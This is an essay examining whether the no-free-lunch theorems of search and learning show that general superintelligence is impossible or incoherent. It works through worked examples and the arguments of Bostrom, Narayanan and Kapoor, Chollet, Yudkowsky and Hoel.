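# No-free-lunch theorems, universal intelligence measures and defining superintelligence over real-world tasks

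## What does it mean to call a machine superintelligent?

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the argument over the dangers of advanced AI assumes that such a system could exist. Some critics argue that a general superintelligence is impossible or that the idea makes no sense, partly on the basis of the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about search and learning. The theorems show, roughly, that no algorithm beats the others when all possible problems count equally. Whether this counts against superintelligence depends on what it means for one system to be more intelligent than another.

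### Tasks, scores and weights

Suppose a landlord has to choose a repairer for three kinds of job: fixing leaking pipes, fixing faulty wiring and painting walls. Each kind of job is a task. Each repairer is an agent, which in the theory means a rule that chooses the next action from everything observed so far. The score is the landlord's grade for the finished work, out of ten.

| | Pipes | Wiring | Paint | Average, all jobs equal | Average, weighted by calls |
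|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Ilse | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Tom is slightly better than Marek if the three kinds of job count equally. But out of every ten calls in this building, five are about pipes, three about wiring and two about paint, and with those weights Marek wins comfortably. A list of tasks with a weight on each is called a task distribution, and changing the weights reversed the ranking here even though neither worker's skill changed. In symbols, an agent *a* has the average score V(*a*) = Σ w(*t*) · s(*a*, *t*), where s(*a*, *t*) is its score on task *t* and the weights w(*t*) add up to 1.

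Whenever each of two agents leads on at least one task, their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Marek ranks above Tom if nearly all the weight is on a task where Marek leads, and Tom ranks above Marek if it is on painting. Ilse does at least as well as either of them on every task and better on some, so no choice of weights can put Marek or Tom ahead. This is called dominance, and it makes weights unnecessary for the ranking, but the ranking still depends on which tasks are listed. If locksmithing were added and Ilse were bad at it, the dominance could disappear. The claim "A is more intelligent than B" is therefore incomplete without a set of tasks and, unless one system dominates the other, weights for those tasks.

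The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that giving a mind a single intelligence score would require sorting cognitive work into types, deciding how much each type counts, grading the system on each, and combining the grades, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at something important. One such model might return a score of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would return a very different one. They doubt that general intelligence is a unified phenomenon. They use the term for the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. This ability varies by degree along a great many dimensions, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine these into one number. That seems right for systems with mixed profiles, such as Marek and Tom, but it matters much less when one system is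 ahead on nearly every dimension.

### Bostrom's "domains of interest"

Bostrom defines a superintelligence, in the wording that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "domains of interest" stands in for a list of tasks that nobody has written out. It gives domains of no interest a weight of zero and doesn't specify whose interest counts.

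Without some such list, the word applies to far too many things. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that dogs are better than people at catching drug smugglers, and would be superintelligent if that were enough. Bostrom's examples of superhuman skill in a narrow domain are calculators, chess programs and bats interpreting sonar. Bostrom also uses the term "domain-specific" superintelligence for such machines. *AI as IA* (2025) distinguishes this from superintelligence in the strict sense, since a domain-specific system vastly surpasses people in one field but is useless outside it.

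"Virtually all" allows exceptions, and "greatly" limits how much they matter. A machine that leads humans by 20 points out of 100 in most domains and trails by 60 in the rest is still ahead overall if the domains where it trails carry less than a quarter of the total weight. With a bigger lead or fewer exceptions, it would stay ahead under a wider range of weightings. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good set a stricter standard, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition allows no exceptions, but it covers only human intellectual activities, which are far fewer than all the problems one could define.

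A test for superintelligence needs an explicit list of tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses a fixed battery of tasks, divided into families. To reach its superintelligence level, a system must beat teams of human experts, or the best automated baselines, on every family, and meet other conditions, such as continuing to improve itself. The score for each family is the average difference in quality between the system's work and the experts', divided by the standard error of that difference. The system wins the family if this score reaches a threshold, such as 2. Because the system must win every family, the test doesn't require weighting the families against one another.

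The battery's designers still choose its tasks, and a system could top it but fail at whatever they left out. The threshold also measures how sure one can be of a lead, not how large it is, so the test omits Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed human performance. In a family of 10,000 tasks, where the differences in quality have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average lead of a fifth of a point would pass.

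### Three claims about generality

People can mean quite different things by "general" superintelligence, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these meanings.

Bostrom calls a machine superintelligent if it is better than humans at most tasks that matter. This definition compares the machine with people on a limited set of tasks, and the machine can fall short on some of them.

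A machine might be called superintelligent if, given enough time and data, it could **learn any computable task**, meaning any task that some computer program could perform. This definition sets no limit on how long learning takes, so a machine that needed ten thousand years to learn Portuguese could satisfy it and still be useless. A machine could also outdo people at medicine, engineering and law without satisfying the definition, because there might be some computable pattern, of no interest to anybody, that it would never learn.

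No machine can be superintelligent if the word means being best at every possible task, as a small example shows. Take two games in which the player calls heads or tails once. One game pays for heads, the other pays for tails, and the player can't know beforehand which game it is in. An agent that calls heads does worse in the second game than an agent that calls tails, and the reverse is true in the first. An agent that picks at random gets half the prize on average in both games, so in each of them some other agent does better.

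That example applies equally to people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that no finite entity could succeed at every goal in every environment, and humans succeed in rather few environments. Nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We cannot detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Yet humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so the phrase must mean the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, on a broad but limited range of tasks. An objection that refutes only the claim to be best at every possible task therefore does not refute Bostrom's claim.

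### Narayanan and Kapoor's charge of incoherence

The dispute over coherence matters for policy because some proposed laws rely on the idea of superintelligence. Their supporters want to keep the most capable AI systems in a few hands, where governments can watch them, in case a future system becomes a superintelligence that nobody can control. The proposals include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose this policy, which they call nonproliferation, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that it concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the harm, and some of their measures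 for it would spread powerful AI more widely. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control if one existed, so the choice of policy depends partly on whether one could exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to superintelligent AI on conceptual rather than empirical grounds, calling it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they put this a little more loosely, calling superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They do not base this claim on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the essay never mentions. The closest they come is to suggest that there may be no single breakthrough algorithm for learning from few examples "across all contexts", which is a conjecture about what researchers will find and is not derived from a theorem.

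Part of their case is that intelligence, especially across species, is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls this reasoning bizarre. It argues that things with many dimensions can still be ordered, and that the dimensions may well correlate. A person, for example, is smarter than a mouse. I would make the argument in terms of tasks, but I reach much the same conclusion.

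A mouse follows a scent better than a person does, so neither is better at every task. But the person scores higher under any weighting of tasks that someone would seriously propose for measuring intelligence. The lack of a single scale therefore makes only close comparisons uncertain.

It is a bigger problem for another way that Bostrom writes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote passages in which a machine starts far below the human baseline, reaches approximate parity with it, and later matches humanity as a whole. Parity does require weighting the tasks. A machine that is far ahead of people at half of all tasks and far behind at the other half is above, at or below the baseline depending on how the tasks are weighted, and there may be no fact about which day it crossed the baseline.

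Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and owe their far greater abilities to knowledge and technology, including AI. They say that because human intelligence can incorporate other intelligences, it "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum of intelligence", and AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people who work with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that this is true by construction, since every improvement in the machine also counts for the human side. This is a good objection, because if a person can always hand the job to the machine without loss, the pair can never score below the machine alone, however capable the machine is. The informative measure would be how much the person adds. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

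They expect AI to surpass humans at few real-world tasks as decisively as it has at chess. They think trained humans are already close to the limit set by chance in forecasting elections and in persuading people to act against their own interests, and they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better. The 2026 reply cites protein structure prediction, where by its figures human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. According to the reply, raw speed explains neither result. The two sides disagree about scores on real tasks, which requires both to understand what superhuman performance on those tasks would be. The prediction about forecasting and persuasion can therefore support the view that superintelligence is unlikely, but hardly the view that it is incoherent.

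Finally, they turn from intelligence to power, "the ability to modify one's environment", which they say is what matters for the effects of AI. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The worry then is that growing capability brings growing power, and growing power brings a loss of human control, whether or not anyone calls the systems superhuman. They would intervene at the step from capability to power, by limiting what AI systems can do in the world. This is a substantive position, but in taking it they concede that the danger, if there is one, would remain even if the word "superintelligence" were proved meaningless.

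### The argument from no free lunch

A separate objection to the idea of superintelligence rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms of a given kind perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given kind. Since a superintelligence would have to run some algorithm, critics conclude that its gains on some problems would be offset by losses on others, so it could not be better in general than a human, or even than blind guessing.

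The main reply is that a superintelligence need only do better on tasks that arise in the real world, and can do worse on problems that nobody will ever meet. Another reply counts every computable task but gives more weight to simpler ones, as the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do in their universal intelligence measure. They measure a task's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the program.

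## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

There are two main no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published one about learning from examples in 1996. In 1997, he and William Macready published one about search, which means looking for a good option among many. The proofs need only some counting, and an example with three boxes is enough to show how they work.

### Guessing an unseen value

Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either holds a coin (1) or is empty (0). There are eight ways to fill them. A player opens A and B, then guesses whether C holds a coin. The table shows how well three guessing rules do in each of the eight cases.

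| Filling (A, B, C) | Guess that C matches B | Guess that C differs from B | Always guess a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 011 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |
| Total right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

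There are 16 possible rules, since a rule must give a guess for each of the four things the player might see in A and B. Each rule is right on four fillings, because the fillings come in pairs, such as 010 and 011, that agree on A and B but differ on C. The player sees the same thing in both cases and so makes the same guess, which is right once and wrong once.

In machine learning terms, the boxes are inputs, their contents are outputs, and the opened boxes are the training set. A filling is a function, which gives each input one output. A learner is a rule that turns a training set into guesses about the other inputs, and its off-training-set error is the share of those guesses that are wrong. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that all learners have the same average off-training-set error. The theorem assumes that there are finitely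 many inputs and outputs, that the average weights every function equally, and that all wrong guesses are equally bad.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short proof that extends the pairing of fillings to any number of boxes. Suppose there are *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* of the inputs.

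1. Each of the *n* − *m* unseen inputs could have any of the *k* outputs, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data.
2. Pick one unseen input and one possible output for it. The other *n* − *m* − 1 unseen inputs are still free, so *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of the functions that fit the data have that output there.
3. The learner has the same data whichever of these functions is the true one, so it makes the same guess every time. That guess is right for *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) functions out of *k*^(*n*−*m*), or one in *k*.

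This holds for every unseen input and every possible training set, so every learner has an average error of 1 − 1/*k*. With coins and boxes, *k* is 2 and the error is one half, the same as guessing at random.

Practitioners often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples, checking which method predicts them best, and adopting that method. Wolpert's theorem implies that adopting the method that predicts them worst, which nobody would do, works just as well on average.

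Prediction rules have the same distribution of errors across all possible histories, as well as the same average. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. A cautious rule therefore can't avoid the history in which it is always wrong by accepting more histories with one or two errors.

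Counting all functions equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decided the contents of each box. The contents of A and B then carry no information about C, so seeing them doesn't help anyone predict it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform average is an unmotivated assumption, and that one can read it as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. This describes the average fairly, but the theorem is still true and rules out a learner that succeeds whatever the world is like.

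The theorem also leaves out the boxes the player has already opened. If they counted towards the score, a player who remembered them would beat one who forgot. Most learning theory counts them, because it measures error over all inputs, but Wolpert considers error on unseen inputs the more natural measure of how well a learner generalises.

### Inductive bias

A learner can beat chance on some functions only if it prefers some predictions to others when the data allow both. Whatever causes this preference is the learner's inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

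Most people would answer 0, because the function f(x) = x fits the data. But 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion. One of the functions that fit is

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the arithmetic wraps round at 19 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so g agrees with f(x) = x on all the data. At 0 it gives 9.

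One might defend the answer 0 on the grounds that f(x) = x is a straight line, and there are only 361 straight lines here, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. Of these polynomials, 19 fit the three observations, and each gives a different value for f(0), so a learner that may use any of them cannot rule out any value. Only one line fits, so a learner restricted to lines must answer 0.

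Other small families also give definite answers. There are 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + *a*x + *b*, and of these only g fits the data. If the true function is g, a learner restricted to this family succeeds, and one restricted to lines fails. Nothing in the three observations favours lines over this family, although it looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from g after seeing the data. A general preference for polynomials of low degree would not be safe either. A function that returns 0 for every number below 10, and 10 for the rest, is easy to describe, but a learner that insists on low degree would do very badly on it.

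This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees of learning theory. Roughly, a learner that chooses from a small family of functions will probably do about as well on new inputs as on its training examples. If a learner can choose only lines and the true function is nothing like a line, the guarantee still holds, but the learner will probably do badly on both. The guarantee makes overfitting (fitting the examples well but failing on new inputs) unlikely, but it doesn't identify which small family contains a good approximation to the true function.

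Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the theorems make learning algorithms look less justified than they are. Many standard methods take both data and a model, which is a set of candidate functions that the user supplies. The inductive bias comes with the model, and one can justify the method by showing that it does as well as possible with whatever model it receives. On this view, cross-validation is more sensible than its opposite, relative to a model. This seems right as an account of what practitioners do, though it leaves the user to choose the bias. The user can't make that choice from experience with past problems without some prior bias, since Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to learning from past problems.

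### Searching for a good option

An engineer who wants the wing shape with the least drag can't test every shape, so she tests one and uses the result to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, treat such a search as a rule that uses all the inputs and outputs seen so far to choose the next input. The outputs come from a function that gives the quality or cost of each input, and the searcher learns about this function only by testing one input at a time.

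The task might be to find a coin in the three boxes in as few looks as possible. The table groups the eight ways of filling the boxes by how soon each of two different searches finds a coin.

| Order of search | First look | Second look | Third look | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 010, 011 | 001 | 000 |
| C, A, B | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 100, 110 | 010 | 000 |

Both searches succeed on the first look for four fillings, on the second for two and on the third for one. Both fail when every box is empty. These counts are the same for any order of opening the boxes, provided the searcher never opens a box twice.

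The general theorem can be proved by counting the functions that give a particular sequence of *m* values, such as "empty, then coin", to a search that never repeats an input. The search always starts at the same input, so the first value settles the function's output there. That value also determines where the search looks next, the second value settles the output at that input, and so on. After *m* looks, *m* outputs are settled and *n* − *m* are free, so *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions produce the sequence. That number is the same for every such search and every sequence of *m* values. Averaged over all functions, any score that depends only on the values found, such as the best value in ten looks or the number of looks needed to reach some target, is therefore the same for every such search.

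Suppose the aim is to find the highest point of a function. Hill climbing moves to the best neighbouring point, and hill descending moves to the worst. Averaged over all functions, both do only as well as random search. Wolpert and Macready also prove a version for functions that change during the search, averaging over every way they could change.

Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to real software. The sets of inputs and outputs must be finite, which is a mild condition because digital computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. The ban on repeated looks matters more. Many practical algorithms don't keep track of which inputs they have tried, and Wolpert and Macready handle this by counting only looks at new inputs. If repeats count, algorithms can differ in average performance. A forgetful searcher who opens box A, then A again, then B will find a coin on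 six of the eight fillings, whereas anyone who opens three different boxes will find one on seven. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that algorithms that revisit inputs violate the theorem's conditions.

Wolpert and Macready measure performance only by the values found, so a search that computes for a year before each evaluation ties with one that computes for a microsecond. The theorem also covers only searches that treat the function as a black box. It excludes branch and bound, a technique that evaluates partial solutions to rule out whole groups of options without checking each one. A program can therefore be better than another, without contradicting the theorem, because it is faster, remembers more or can use the problem's internal structure.

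### Which sets of problems produce a tie?

Searches tie under a uniform average over all functions, but they can also tie under a uniform average over a smaller set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for this in 2001, and *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) restates it. All non-repeating searches tie on the set, by every measure of performance and after any number of looks, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the outputs of any function in the set among its inputs always gives a function in the set.

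Shuffling three boxes moves coins around but never changes how many there are. It can turn 100 into 010 or 001, but not into 110. The eight fillings therefore form four groups: one filling with no coins, three with one coin, three with two coins and one with three coins. A closed set contains all or none of each group. There are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways to choose at least one group, so only 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of fillings produce a tie.

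The set containing only 100 and 010 fails the test because 001 is missing. On this set, a searcher who opens the boxes in the order A, B, C needs 1.5 looks on average, while one who uses the order C, A, B needs 2.5. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, also studies searches that differ only in the order of their looks, to find out when the equal average stops reflecting benchmark results. The study uses functions with two possible outputs so that every function can be checked.

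Closed sets become very rare as problems grow. For *n* inputs and *k* outputs, Igel and Toussaint give the number of non-empty closed sets as 2^*g* − 1, where *g* is the number of groups, equal to the binomial coefficient C(*n* + *k* − 1, *n*). Adding one box to the example gives 31 closed sets out of 65,535. A set of functions picked at random is therefore almost certainly not closed, but this is weak evidence about practice, because nobody picks practical problems by drawing sets at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise this in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* and offer a better argument. Suppose the inputs are places on a map, the outputs are heights, and the highest and lowest heights in the terrain are never next to each other. Shuffling the heights could put those two side by side, so the terrains that obey this rule don't form a closed set. Many practical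 problems plausibly have a similar limit on how sharply neighbouring options differ.

A failed test implies only that some search beats some other search by some measure of performance. The margin may be tiny, and the measure may be one that nobody cares about. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "free appetizer".

A closed set can, however, consist entirely of simple functions. If one of a million boxes holds a coin, about 20 bits are enough to say which one, whereas an arbitrary arrangement of coins in the boxes takes a million bits to describe. Yet the one-coin arrangements form a closed set, and every search that doesn't repeat itself needs 500,000.5 looks on average to find the coin. (For *n* inputs of which *s* are solutions, the average is (*n* + 1)/(*s* + 1) looks.) Schumacher, Vose and Whitley, in a passage quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, observe that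 searches perform equally well over a closed set whether or not the set is compressible. So even when problems are simple, a searcher can do better than others only if it has some reason to look in one place before another.

This condition applies to search but not to learning. Suppose one of three boxes, A, B and C, holds a coin. A player who has opened A and B knows whether the coin is in C, because it is there only if the other two are empty. A rule for guessing C can therefore be right every time on this closed set, even though no order of search is better than another.

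### Unequal weights

Some real problems occur more often than others, and Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to cover any weighting of functions. All search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if functions that differ only by a shuffle of their outputs have equal weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this "block uniformity".

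The condition allows some very uneven weights. If each box independently has a one-in-ten chance of holding a coin, the empty filling has a weight of 0.729 and the full one has a weight of 0.001. Every order of search still does equally well, because fillings with the same number of coins have equal weights. The three fillings with a single coin, for example, each weigh 0.081. As Wolpert and Macready warn, non-uniform weights in the real world are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the theorem. They accept that no class of problems a practitioner faces will have uniform weights, but argue that structure in the problems justifies choosing an algorithm only if the practitioner knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm.

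They support this with a further theorem, which shows that the algorithms also tie when the average runs over all possible ways of weighting the functions. This is consistent with Igel and Toussaint's result that weights chosen at random satisfy their condition with probability zero. Under almost any particular weighting, some search has an advantage over another by some measure, but which search has it depends on the weighting. Someone who knows only that the weights are uneven therefore doesn't know which search to use.

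Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasizes the formula behind these results more than the tie. An algorithm's expected performance is the same kind of weighted average used to rank the landlord's repairers, with functions in place of repair jobs and each function weighted by the probability of meeting it. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches these probabilities, or is "aligned" with them, in Wolpert's term. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) have presumably produced algorithms that match the versions researchers care about.

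Wolpert also denies that the theorems imply that the uniform average describes the world. He treats it as a tool for proving results about other averages and for comparing algorithms. For example, if an algorithm beats random search on some set of functions, it must lose to random search by the same total margin on all the other functions, even if those functions never occur.

### Differences that survive the average

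Two searches with the same average can still perform differently on individual problems. In the table above, the order A, B, C finds a coin one look sooner than C, A, B on three fillings (100, 010 and 110). C, A, B is sooner on only two, by one look on 011 and two looks on 001. Each order therefore saves three looks in total, and the theorem requires these totals to be equal. But C, A, B is never more than one look slower than A, B, C, while A, B, C can be two looks slower.

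Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid losing badly to a rival could use it to choose between algorithms without knowing anything about the weights. Each search's own worst case doesn't help with that choice, because every search has the same worst case over all functions. Wolpert and Macready knew little about how common such distinctions are, beyond a proof that they can't arise while two searches have looked at entirely different inputs. In 2020, Wolpert speculated that such a distinction might eventually justify choosing cross-validation over its opposite, which the averages can't do. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2023) describes a rich set of free lunches that concern correlations between the errors of different algorithms.

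The learning theorem also holds only for certain ways of penalizing mistakes. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and the penalty is the square of the distance between the guess and the truth. A learner that always guesses 1 has an average penalty of 2/3, while one that always guesses 0 has an average penalty of 5/3. This is a free lunch, but it involves no learning, because the gain comes from guessing the middle value and not from the training data.

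In co-evolution, where candidates develop by competing with one another, some algorithms do better than others on average over all possible problems. Suppose a player has two strategies and will face two opponents. Each strategy either wins (1) or loses (0) against each opponent, which gives 16 possible tables of results. The player tests strategy 1 against the first opponent, then enters one of the strategies in a contest where it must beat both. A sensible player keeps strategy 1 if it won the test and switches to strategy 2 if it lost, because a strategy that has lost to one opponent can't beat both. This wins the contest in 6 of the 16 tables, while doing the reverse wins in only 2. The search theorem doesn't apply because the final score depends on results the player hasn't seen as well as on those from the test.

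## Do the theorems make general superintelligence impossible or incoherent?

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better machine, which would design a better one still, until people were far behind. Chollet objected that there is no general problem-solving ability for this process to improve. He wrote that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this as a fact, because under the theorem "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes and answers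 the passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and he thought experience supports this. Programs that play Go or sort images do nothing else, and he argued that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are in being octopuses. He asked whether a newborn human brain, transplanted into an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use its new body or even live more than a few days.

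### The step that fails

Chollet gives the theorem only a couple of sentences and leaves several premises unstated. As an argument against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, it would have to go something like this:

1. A superintelligence, like a human brain, would run some algorithm.
2. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well, and no better than random guessing.
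3. So a superintelligence would have no advantage over a human on that average.
4. A system with no advantage on that average has no advantage on the tasks people care about.
5. Bostrom's definition requires a large advantage on nearly all the tasks people care about.
6. So nothing can be a superintelligence.

Premise 2 already goes beyond the theorems, which cover guessing a function's unseen outputs and searching a black box. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, inventing a technology or carrying out a plan in the real world is not much like guessing the results of secret die rolls. Still, a critic could try to recast planning as predicting which actions will work, so it is worth granting premise 2 to see whether the rest of the argument is sound.

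The argument fails because premise 4 is false. In the example of the three boxes, the rule "guess that C matches B" is right on four of the eight fillings, like every other rule. But suppose whoever fills the boxes always puts the same value in B and C, so that only 000, 011, 100 and 111 occur. Then the rule is right every time and the opposite rule is wrong every time, even though the two still tie over all eight fillings.

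The losses elsewhere needn't be large, either. Suppose there are a million possible problems, people care about a thousand of them, and on those a machine scores 90 where a human scores 50. For the overall averages to be equal, the machine must score a total of 40,000 points less than the human on the other 999,000 problems, or about 0.04 points less per problem. The real number of possible problems is far larger than a million, so the average loss could be far smaller.

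Yudkowsky, in the MIRI reply, makes the same objection in terms of physics. In a universe where the future had no compact relation to the past, people and machines alike would do badly. But the actual universe has low entropy, by which he means orderly. For example, every electron has the same charge, on the Moon as well as on Earth. He uses coin-flip prediction to argue that a broad learner can exploit many kinds of pattern while losing little where there are none, so the lunch may not be free but is "not all that expensive". AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* argues more briefly that an artificial general intelligence only has to perform well in one universe.

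In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, since it amounts to the statement that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He wrote that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He considered Chollet's certainty and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty on the other side equally unwarranted. Chollet's essay also argued that most intelligence resides in culture and that extraordinarily intelligent people don't get correspondingly extraordinary results. Neither claim depends on the theorem, so the failure of premise 4 doesn't affect them.

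It also doesn't show that a superintelligence is possible. Wolpert and Macready warned that structure in the problems helps only an algorithm that fits the structure. And some impossibility results of this general type do apply to the real world. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an earlier piece by Yudkowsky, gives the example of the second law of thermodynamics, which prohibits perpetual motion in our universe. But the second law constrains processes that occur, while the no-free-lunch theorems show that algorithms perform equally well on average over a collection of problems, nearly all of which never occur. The theorems don't limit how well an algorithm does on the few that do.

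### Humans and lizards

The six steps above also apply if we compare humans with lizards instead of superintelligence with humans. Human and lizard brains both run some algorithm, and all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. By premise 4, humans then have no advantage over lizards on the tasks people care about. But humans are much better than lizards at arithmetic, medicine and building bridges, so the argument must contain a mistake.

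The comparison comes from a reader's comment on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's site, below an essay that uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against superintelligence. In the Arbital piece, Yudkowsky argues more generally that because the human brain is a physical system, any no-free-lunch argument against machine intelligence in general would also apply to the brain, and must therefore "Prove Too Much".

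Lizards, like mice, are better than people at some things. Geckos, for example, can run up walls and catch flies. Humans come out ahead only because humans chose the tasks, as a defender of the argument might point out, but Bostrom's definition also relies on a list of domains that interest people. Anyone who thinks such a list makes superiority meaningless must also accept that humans are not meaningfully superior to lizards, or doctors to coin tosses.

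The test is limited, because humans being far above lizards doesn't mean that anything could be far above humans. Humans could be at a boundary where any gain in one ability requires a loss in another. The reader who proposed the comparison accepts that such a boundary may exist, but thinks humans could be a long way from it. Similarly, a machine can be extremely fast by human standards and still stay below the speed of light. To rescue the argument, a critic would need evidence from biology, computer science or engineering that human abilities are close to the boundary, since an average over all functions contains no information about where humans are.

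### Hoel's principle and Richards's guess

In an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in July 2017, Hoel accepts that the theorems are true but doesn't base the argument on them, because they cover all possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. Hoel instead proposes a broader "No Free Lunch principle" meant to apply across evolution, learning and engineering. Under this principle, adapting an organism or a neural network to do one thing implicitly handicaps it at something else. Hoel concludes that there will always be many kinds of intelligence and never one that beats the rest.

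Hoel supports the principle mainly with an analogy to a "superorganism", which would be fitter in every environment than the fittest organism now living there. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says that such a creature can be defined but is not possible, and that likewise no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination. He also cites research by Julian Togelius, who designs AI systems that play computer games. In one of Togelius's comparisons, no program did well across all the games, even though the games were fairly similar.

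The analogy sets a much higher standard than Bostrom's definition. A superorganism has to beat every specialist in that specialist's own habitat, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat humans, who hold hardly any of the records on Hoel's list. Humans can't outswim orcas, but they live on every continent and have walked on the Moon. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers Chollet's remark about the octopus by arguing that natural selection prepared neither humans nor octopuses for the Moon, but humans got there because the problem they solve is general enough to carry over from air to a vacuum. He allows that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too specialised to run an octopus's body, but he expects that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

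In a note since added to the end of the essay, Hoel concedes that individual agents can now do very well at many tasks without switching between separate modules, and predicts AI with human-equivalent general abilities within Hoel's lifetime. Hoel still stands by the principle and the claim that true superintelligence is impossible. This may be partly a matter of definition, since Hoel reserves the word for an entity to which humans would seem like children at the least and like ants at the most. But if the trade-offs are loose enough for one system to match the whole range of human abilities, Hoel needs a reason why they should tighten just above the human level, and doesn't offer one.

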